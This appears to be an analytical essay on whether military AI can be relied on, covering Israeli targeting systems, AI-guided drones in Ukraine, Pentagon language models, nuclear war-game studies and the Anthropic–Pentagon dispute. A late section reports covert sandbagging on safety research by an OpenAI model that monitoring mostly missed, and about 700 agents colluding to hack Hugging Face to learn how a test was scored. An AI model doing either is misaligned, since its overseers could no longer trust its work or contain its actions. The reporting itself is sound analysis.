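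### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used two systems to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) mainly recommends buildings and equipment, while Lavender scores people. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, writes in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* that with such tools the Israeli military went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Sullivan adds that outsiders cannot determine how well the systems perform.

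Most public claims about Lavender's accuracy come from an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call by Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that about 90% belonged to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army then approved the system for wide use. If 10% of the 37,000 were wrong, Lavender had marked about 3,700 people by mistake.

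The quality of the check was a bigger weakness than the size of the sample. With 400 names, chance would usually move the result by no more than three percentage points in either direction. But the staff presumably compared Lavender's results with intelligence files, not with certain knowledge of who was a fighter. If the files listed a man as a militant because he had an old phone that once belonged to one, both Lavender and the checker could repeat the error. One officer also said that the training data had included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative", and a model can score well against a loose definition while still picking out the wrong people.

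The 90% also applies only to the cut-off score the army used when it took the sample. Officers told Abraham that the number of targets depended on where the army set this cut-off. If commanders lower it to get more names, they will usually add people with weaker evidence against them, which raises the error rate. The army would need a new sample to measure that increase.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, since Hamas's armed wing has no women fighters. This check catches any woman whom Lavender marked by mistake, but it lets through every man on the list, including any policeman, militant's brother or man who shares a militant's name.

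The Israeli military rejects this account. It says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify each target under international law. But if analysts rarely question the scores in a database, those scores can still act as recommendations, so the main question is how analysts used the system. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of how long reviews took and how many targets analysts rejected.

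More targets can also mean less valuable ones. An army that finds 50 targets in a year will probably choose those it values most, while one that wants 100 a day has to go further down the list. Sullivan points out that the law of armed conflict requires an army to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each strike separately, but not to add up the harm over a campaign. So even if every target were lawful and correctly identified, a system that multiplied the number of targets could greatly increase the number of civilians killed. Lavender's error rate doesn't measure whether those deaths would bring Israel any closer to its aims.

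### What would count as evidence?

| Measure | Evidence that would help | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Numbers of targets proposed, approved and struck, with the staff time spent on each | The military and its suppliers, who publish selected totals |
| Identification | Tests on recent images from the war zone, including false alarms, and random checks of approved targets | The military and its suppliers, who publish very little |
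| Aim | Images from before and after each strike | The military, and sometimes outsiders with satellite images |
| Effect | Predictions made before the strikes, compared with what the enemy could do afterwards | The governments on both sides |

A good test of identification would have analysts review the same images in the same amount of time, with and without the AI system, and count both the targets they found and the false ones they approved. The 18th Airborne Corps could run this test in its exercises, where the organisers know what every object is. The result would be more useful than the 60% figure, because an army needs to know how well people and software do together. But practice targets are usually easier to recognise than a camouflaged launcher or a militant in a crowd, so the army would also need evidence from war.

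In war, nobody has a complete record of which targets were correctly identified. Sullivan cites military research that found misidentification caused about half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians between 2007 and 2012, before Maven existed. People tend to see what they expect to see, and officers have reasons to record a doubtful strike as a success. An army could reduce these biases by having different analysts use later images and reports to review a random sample of strikes, without knowing what the first team concluded.

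The same audit could test whether human reviewers catch the system's errors. If 10% of the system's flags were wrong but reviewers had rejected only 1% of all flags, they would have missed at least 90% of the errors. An army may already have much of the data for this, since Maven can store damage assessments alongside the original targets. But War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon relies on performance tests supplied by the vendors, who have an interest in the result.

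Outsiders can sometimes investigate a strike. In Minab, they used satellite images to date the wall, found the school's website and identified the missile from its fragments. They could do this because the building was a school and more than 150 people had died there. If a missile hits a farmer's truck on an empty road because a network misclassified it as a launcher, the military may record a destroyed launcher, and no one is likely to check.

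## Do AI-guided drones and vessels work in combat and in trials?

The strongest public evidence that military AI can do what armies buy it for comes from Ukraine, which uses AI to guide small drones through the last part of their flight. A strike by one of these drones is easier to check than a list of targets, because another drone can film the result.

### How a drone can hit a target through jamming

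Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot wears goggles that show video from the drone's camera, steers by radio and crashes the drone into the target, detonating its explosive. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the same frequencies, so the drone can't pick out the pilot's commands.

Drones often lose their radio link to the pilot close to the target. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres a second loses its link 300 metres from a truck. It needs another 15 seconds to arrive. A truck travelling at 36 kilometres an hour will have moved 150 metres by then, so a drone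 aimed at the spot where the truck was when the link failed will miss.

With AI guidance, the pilot places a cursor over a truck and flips a switch while the radio link still works. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that costs about $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the truck in the camera's images, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline, all without a radio signal. Because the pilot has already chosen the target, a drone with this module is not a fully autonomous weapon.

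The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian attack on a Russian drone team in warehouses near the border. After jammers stopped two ordinary drones, the Ukrainians sent a Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the American AI commission. The Bumblebee lost its signal during the dive but still hit the building. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed anyone inside.

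### How often do the drones hit?

The best-known estimate, from the CSIS paper of March 2025, is that AI guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but nobody measured them in a trial. The figures resemble an earlier forecast in GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* that AI could raise the hit rate from 30–50% to 80%, so some interviewees may have been repeating an expectation. The Bumblebee's rate of "over 70%" comes from a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026).

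Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, counted the results of strikes by drones without AI guidance during his six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. In 43% of flights, the drone reached a correctly identified target and exploded on it. Including missions the team declined because of weather, faults or interference lowers the rate to 20–30%. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of flights.

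Jajcay's numbers allow a rough check on what guidance could add. The table assumes that it would have saved every flight lost to enemy jamming, that a flight costs $500 (Jajcay's figure) and that a guidance module adds $100:

| Case | Hits per 100 flights | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| No AI guidance, as Jajcay counted | 43 | $1,160 |
| The saved flights hit as often as flights that escaped jamming | 62 | $960 |
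| Every saved flight hits | 74 | $810 |

The success rates in the last two rows are fairly close to the one in the CSIS paper, but they are only about 1.4 to 1.7 times Jajcay's starting rate, whereas CSIS reports a three- to fourfold gain. The estimates therefore differ mainly in how often drones succeed without AI. The calculation could overstate the benefit of guidance, because a long-range jammer might stop a drone before the pilot can lock on to a target. It could also understate the benefit, since guidance might correct some pilots' mistakes and let teams fly missions they would otherwise decline. Even so, the module would pay for itself if it raised the number of hits by more than a fifth.

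Hits also differ in how much they achieve. Ukrainian operators told CSIS they expect guided drones to strike within a "reasonable" radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it. Most of the targets that Jajcay's team attacked had already been hit by another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb from a reusable drone, which costs less than $100 a shot. A better hit rate would not have made those flights much more useful.

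In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported on its first large test of AI guidance with the same scenario and pass mark for every maker (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts.

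This is good evidence that the guidance works on a moving vehicle, but it doesn't establish a hit rate, because a drone that hit half the time would have an even chance of passing the test. The ministry's announcement also doesn't mention jamming, decoys or bad weather.

### How widely does Ukraine use AI guidance?

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of its total for the year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. It probably fell well short. At the end of that year, The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. However, one company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules.

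Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones grew quickly in 2026. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance spread from FPV drones to larger winged drones, which began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly in the spring. Trench Art (2026) reported that one Ukrainian corps was flying so many of these winged drones, called Hornets, up to 100 miles behind the front that they occasionally crossed paths. Ukraine has also tested an interceptor in combat against Shahed attack drones. An operator picks the target, and software then handles the launch, chase and final lock, according to *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*.

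In September, the defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since January. It gave no starting number, so the increase doesn't show what share of hits used AI guidance. Ukraine hit about 180,000 targets with drones in May. If AI-guided hits rose from 100 to 1,000 a month, they would make up less than 1% of that total, but if they rose from 5,000 to 50,000, they would make up more than a quarter.

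Ukraine can also avoid jamming without AI by using fibre-optic drones. These take commands through a thin cable that unreels behind them, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that both Russia and Ukraine had turned to cables after having problems with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025. In one video from that period, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris.

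Cables can snag, they make it hard to circle a target, and in 2025 ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone. A cable would also be impractical for a Hornet flying 100 miles. AI guidance is therefore most valuable at long range, while at short range it competes with cable, which is simpler and works in a way everyone understands.

### Weather, decoys and cost

AI guidance can't help a drone that can't fly or see. Jajcay's team could not fly in strong wind, rain, snow or fog, and few of its drones had night vision, although Ukrainian winter nights last 14 hours. About a quarter of the drones had faults that grounded them. Cold also drains batteries, and the Kyiv Independent's *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* describes crews keeping interceptors warm until launch.

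The CSIS paper says that inflatable tanks and false artillery confuse recognition software, but also that AI can pick out decoys that fool people. It gives no test results for either claim. Decoys should matter more when a drone searches for targets alone than when a pilot chooses the target and the software only has to follow it.

Soldiers and technicians who work with AI-enhanced weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. AI guidance could still raise the average hit rate a lot, because skilled pilots are scarce and even they lose their drones to jamming. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the guidance in a day or less, while Jajcay says that training a highly proficient pilot can take months.

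Longer flights require more expensive drones. A Hornet costs just under $10,000 to make, according to CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. That is up to 20 times the cost of one of Jajcay's FPV flights. The price may still be a bargain if the drone destroys a loaded fuel truck, but an army can't afford to miss as often.

### Failures in American trials

American companies have had less success. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. In a Navy test in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats failed and sat idle in the water. That August, a test of Anduril's Anvil counter-drone system started a fire that burned 22 acres in Oregon.

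A boat that stops is safer than one that carries on blindly, but when so many stop in a single test, a shared fault is a likely cause. A stopped boat can also cause a collision. Reuters reported that in another Navy test off California, in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat rammed it and vaulted over its deck. Saronic and BlackSea, two of Anduril's competitors, made those boats.

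Anduril told Reuters that the failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that it pushes its systems to the limit "so that we can learn, iterate, and improve". This is a reasonable defence. A company whose tests never fail is probably making them too easy, and testing lets engineers fix a fault that sets fire to a field in Oregon before it endangers a base. Reporters also have more reason to write about a crash than an uneventful voyage.

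But calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures as well as the "hundreds of tests." Anduril would make a stronger case by publishing how many tests failed, whether the same faults came back after repairs, and whether the failure rate is falling.

Front-line soldiers from the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that Anduril's Altius drones crashed and missed their targets, so they stopped using them in 2024 and have not fielded them since. TechCrunch reports Anduril's reply that such problems are typical of weapons development and don't point to underlying flaws. That defence doesn't cover the failures in Ukraine, because soldiers were already depending on the drones in combat.

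These cases provide little evidence about opacity, because the public accounts don't trace any of the failures to a learned model. Faults in ordinary software, engines or radios can also stop a boat or bring down a drone. The cases do show that a product can fall well short of its maker's claims, and that users can discover this quickly when they can see the result.

### Why narrow tasks are easier to judge

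Guiding a drone to a truck is a narrow task, because the pilot has already chosen the target and the software only has to hit it. A second drone can show the result within seconds, and a miss with an FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars. If a unit's hit rate falls from 70% to 40% when Russian forces start using a new kind of netting, it will score about 12 hits in its next 30 flights instead of the usual 21, and will soon notice. The unit can then switch to another weapon or ask for an update, even if nobody knows how the network works.

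The Ukrainian military bases some of its purchasing on such feedback. Units earn points for each confirmed hit and exchange them for drones and other equipment, according to *Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones* (2026). LB.ua's *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026) reports that the defence ministry puts 80% of its resources into weapons that battlefield data shows to be effective and 20% into new technology. However, an army can't calculate its hit rate unless it also records misses. Jajcay says that the precise strikes in popular videos are rare exceptions.

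Broad tasks seldom provide this kind of feedback. If software recommends bombing a depot to slow an offensive, and the offensive stalls a month later, the cause could be the bombing, the rain or a dispute between generals. Sullivan points out that a judge will notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, whereas secrecy and confusion hide many errors in war. Drone guidance is a partial exception, because crews see most of their misses even if the public doesn't.

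An army can therefore depend on a system that nobody can explain if its failures are minor, visible and frequent enough to measure. The CSIS paper calls full autonomy high-risk unless operators can understand how the AI makes decisions. That is probably too strict for the last 500 metres of a flight towards a truck that a pilot has chosen.

Worry about errors is more reasonable for a drone that finds targets without an operator. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who warns that after an error on a 200-kilometre flight, a drone could threaten friendly troops or civilians. Its owner might never find out. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes a captured Russian drone that finds targets by itself and neither sends nor receives signals, so nobody can jam it. But such a drone also can't send back a picture of what it hit.

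Rare failures are a problem even on short flights. If a guidance system turned towards friendly troops once in 10,000 flights, a unit could fly it 1,000 times and still have about a 90% chance of never seeing this happen.

### Testing foreign weapons at the front

Foreign companies can get this kind of feedback through "Test in Ukraine", a scheme run by Brave1, the Ukrainian government's technology programme. They try out their weapons in combat conditions and receive performance data and comments from soldiers and engineers. Sullivan quotes the head of Brave1 telling companies that "there's no need to wait months for testing permits".

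Companies can learn things at the front that they would struggle to learn at home. The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming cut it off from its operators. Skydio's teams visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024. Their next model, the X10D, can resist jamming and navigate without GPS, according to CSIS. No one needed to explain a neural network to find the X2's weakness. The requirements did not address it because they were written with wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan in mind.

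Sullivan objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer when a weapon fails, and that the programme is fast because it lacks the usual safeguards. A failed strike gives the company useful data, but the soldiers who launched it still face the enemy and may have revealed their position. They can refuse to use a bad weapon again, as the SBU did with the Altius, but only after it has failed. Ukraine may still gain, because it gets new weapons early and has a strong interest in having their faults fixed.

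Companies can reduce this risk to soldiers by testing on a range first. In 2024 the American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone at a Ukrainian range against seven powerful jammers at once. After it passed, Ukrainian forces flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike.

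## Can language models be relied on for military advice and staff work?

An officer can't judge a language model's advice by its results as easily as a drone crew can judge a strike, because a plan's outcome doesn't always show whether the plan was good. Even so, the Pentagon has given about three million people access to language models.

### From travel forms to operational planning

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, started in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The portal handles sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon expects ChatGPT to help mainly with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave the example of filling out travel forms.

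Pentagon staff have taken up commercial AI tools quickly. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that 80,000 of them used such tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million did by June. In September, a senior official said that the department's AI portal, GenAI.mil, had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). These numbers show that the portal is popular. Staff would presumably abandon a useless tool, but they might keep using one that writes convincing text with errors in it.

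Language models do more consequential work on classified networks. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the Pentagon's uses of Claude included intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). War on the Rocks reports that on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models to its most secret networks from one to eight.

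The Army is also building AI agents to help run, defend and attack computer networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October that people still check all of the agents' work, and that the command will let the agents do more on their own as they prove reliable (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)).

Mistakes do much more harm in some of these jobs than in others. If a model fills out a travel form wrongly, a clerk sends it back, but a commander might start a war if the model misjudges why an enemy has moved its missiles. Filling out millions of travel forms correctly would be little evidence that a model can judge an enemy's intentions.

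Even routine use can create sensitive information. Garrett Lee, who sells security software to governments for Broadcom, gives a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans could predict which units will struggle over the next 60 days, although no single document contains that assessment. The assessment would be valuable to an enemy, but the staff who asked for it might not think to protect it.

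### Does a 200-hour report now take five hours?

The best-known figure for the benefit of language models comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Rogelberg reports that Michael told an event at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that a language model could draft a report to Congress from his papers in five hours instead of 200.

He seems to have been estimating. Rogelberg doesn't say which report it was, who counted the hours, or whether the five hours include checking the draft, and the Pentagon did not answer Fortune's questions. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write what the team itself considered its best report in five years.

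In November, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, made more specific claims. According to MeriTalk, he said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and that another cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These claims, too, come from the person whose team built the tools.

A large saving is still plausible, even after someone checks the draft, because language models are good at drafting from documents they are given. Suppose a report makes 200 factual statements and an officer needs three minutes to check each one against its source. Checking takes ten hours, so the whole job takes 15 hours, which is less than a tenth of 200 hours. Skipping the check would be a mistake even with a very good model. If each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, the draft contains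 two errors on average and has an 87% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

Writing reports to Congress faster would save the department little time overall. Congress required about 1,400 of them in 2020. If each took 195 fewer hours, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, about the work of 140 people. A noticeable gain in military strength would have to come from other tasks.

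The Pentagon writes so many reports that it could measure the time saved fairly easily. It could have some teams write their reports with GenAI.mil and others without, count all the hours, including those spent on corrections, and ask reviewers who don't know which is which to grade the results. It might also quiz the officials in charge about their programmes afterwards. Writing a report forces someone to find out how a programme is going, so an official who only skims a draft may know less than one who wrote the report.

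### How often do the models get facts wrong?

War on the Rocks reported in 2026 that frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions on HalluLens, a test of how often language models make things up. When asked about things that don't exist, the models invented an answer up to 94% of the time.

These figures are probably out of date. War on the Rocks doesn't name the models, but HalluLens came out in April 2025, and its original results cover models from 2024, such as GPT-4o. The range is also wide, and a department choosing a model would care about the 27% and could ignore the model that got 85% wrong.

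The short questions also test what a model has retained from its training. An officer who uploads a manual and asks for a summary gives the model an easier task. The Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, similarly draws on a collection of approved guidance to identify which waiver an applicant needs. It can still misinterpret the guidance, but the recruiter can look up the passage.

The questions about things that don't exist are closer to intelligence work. An analyst may ask about a brigade whose name a translator has garbled, or one that the enemy has invented. A useful assistant would reply that it can find no such brigade, because describing its equipment and commander would reinforce the translator's error or help the enemy's deception.

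No error rate for the models now on GenAI.mil appears to be public. The most useful figure would come from the Pentagon's own work, for example from a random sample of answers that specialists had checked against the documents. It would also need to be recent, because under Hegseth's 30-day rule the department could easily replace a model before a careful study of it comes out.

### Nuclear crises in simulation

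Unlike factual claims, advice on whether to threaten an enemy can't be checked against known correct answers, so researchers have put language models into war games to see what they choose.

Two studies from 2024 started this line of work. Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their choices when the scenario changed. The models in both studies are long obsolete.

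In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game with three newer models. They played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games over territory, alliances or the survival of a regime. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one and told only the side that had made the choice.

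| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or launched strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (both times through a simulated accident) |

Each model played only 14 times, counting a game against itself as two, so one result changes a model's rate by seven percentage points. The differences between the models could be luck, but the high overall rate of nuclear use is harder to explain by chance.

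Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons as one of the six sides it played and lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a time limit, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game, Gemini flagged the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats were hiding preparations for a real strike, but it predicted another empty threat and lost when GPT-5.2 struck. An officer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in exercises without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it would behave under one.

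Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, and the models chose none of them in 329 turns. They sometimes fought less hard, but they never offered a compromise, even when they were losing. Human leaders have compromised in real crises. In 1962 the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, and the United States quietly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

### A larger test with different results

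*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (August 2026) is a much larger test from researchers at CSIS and the military supplier Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios for it, about half on how far to escalate a crisis and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

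Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of these answers recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons.

The answers were also unstable. On questions about escalation, a model answered each prompt five times, with nothing changed but the order of the options. It gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see a single confident recommendation and have no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

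Part of this instability comes from a setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. An engineer could reduce the randomness, but that would make the model's answers more consistent without making them better, and the officer would lose the useful warning that disagreement between answers provides. Asking the same question five times and comparing the answers takes little effort. It isn't a complete safeguard, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

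Some of the variation was reasonable. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States. Real countries have different doctrines, and a good adviser should take them into account, so Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference a bias. They didn't have human experts answer the same questions, so nobody knows whether five generals would agree more often than five runs of a model, though a commander would probably hear about it if the generals disagreed.

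### Does behaviour in a game predict advice in a crisis?

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Of the sides it played in Payne's game, 64% used nuclear weapons, but it recommended using them in fewer than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study.

Part of this gap comes from the difference in units. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model counted as using nuclear weapons if it did so even once in a game. With a 2% chance on each of 16 independent turns, the chance per game would be 28% (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That is still less than half of 64%, so the setting probably made a large difference. Payne put the model in charge of a country in a contest with a winner and a loser, while Jensen and colleagues asked it to pick a recommendation from a list, with no opponent responding.

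Neither setting is much like a headquarters, where a staff officer can ask follow-up questions, request more intelligence or propose something that isn't on the list. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models rejected the listed choices in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation instead. The models' refusal to compromise in Payne's game may therefore reflect the game more than the advice they would give a general.

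A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. A model that has read thousands of accounts of war games, in which nobody dies, could reasonably act more boldly in one than it would when advising a government. It could just as easily treat a real crisis as an exercise, since it receives both as text.

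Militaries learn from human war games despite similar problems, because a game can reveal a mistake that nobody had thought of. Payne's results are useful in the same way, since they give an army specific things to look for in its own system, such as whether the advice turns more violent as a deadline approaches. But they can't show how often the advice will be bad. An army would have to test the system it uses, with its own instructions, documents and tools, since any of these can change the answers.

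### When a model departs from its instructions

An unstable adviser may still be trying to do what its user wants. Two reports from 2026 describe models that did something else.

In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some AI safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable and about 10% when it was safety research. The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the problem, and the company did not find the exact cause.

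This means the quality of a staff paper could depend on its purpose. Suppose a model writes a thin plan for a blockade because of what the plan is for, though it could write a better one. The commander might conclude from the plan that the blockade is a bad idea. An open refusal would do less damage, because the staff could then write the plan themselves. Nobody has shown that models do this with military work, and an earlier OpenAI model showed almost no gap. But an army could test for it as OpenAI did, by giving the model equally hard tasks with different purposes and comparing the results.

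METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published the other report in August. METR investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

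The agents were already working on hacking tasks, so the incident doesn't show how often an agent that sorts supply requests would do anything similar. The incident is much more relevant to Army Cyber Command. If a military agent broke into a neutral country's network because that seemed like a shortcut, the country would blame the United States and might not believe that nobody had ordered the break-in. The daily checks that Eubank describes would help, but an agent can do a great deal in a day. Limits on which networks an agent can reach would work faster. The number of agents involved is also a reason not to rely on many copies of one model to check each other's behavior.

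### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The biggest public fight over whether the military can rely on language models began with a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic, the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks, would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "any lawful use".

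Amodei set out Anthropic's reasons on 26 February 2026. The company objected to surveillance on civil liberties grounds and to fully autonomous weapons largely because of their unreliability. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, and said that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical too. But he wrote that today's frontier models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make these weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

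Amodei gave no failure rates to support his claim, but it is easy to believe of a language model choosing targets by itself, because models often contradict themselves on harder questions. It applies less to autonomous weapons in general, many of which would use small image-recognition networks like those on Ukrainian drones.

The Pentagon made its own reliability argument, that a supplier with a veto is a danger. People could die if Claude refused an order in the middle of an operation, or if Anthropic changed it so that it would. The Pentagon's position also has a democratic justification, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. War on the Rocks accepts that leaving such decisions to companies is a problem, but argues that the Pentagon is badly placed to insist on deciding alone while it can't properly check what its suppliers deliver.

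On 27 February Hegseth ordered the department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei says no American company had ever received. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, while American forces were using it in the war with Iran. Amodei had already pointed out that the Pentagon's threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a security risk and another treated it as essential. In May the government was defending the label in court while looking for ways to use Mythos, then Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyberattacks (Axios' *Government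 doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the label during the case |
| August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Struck down the label under one law as unlawful retaliation |
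| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the label under the other law, by two votes to one |

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) covers the two spring rulings. In August, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

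The September ruling depended on what counts as a risk. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case requires a bad motive, and that the appeals court did not dispute her finding that Anthropic had none. The majority held that the other law requires no such motive and that risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought both laws require malice.

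The judges in the majority concluded that Hegseth could reasonably fear a refusal in combat. They relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that an operation the Pentagon was considering would break its terms of use. They did not decide how likely a refusal in combat was, or whether any language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

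A contract for "any lawful use" would only partly remove that fear. Such a contract stops the supplier from objecting, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. Even a model from a more willing company could refuse a lawful request, or carry it out badly without any indication.

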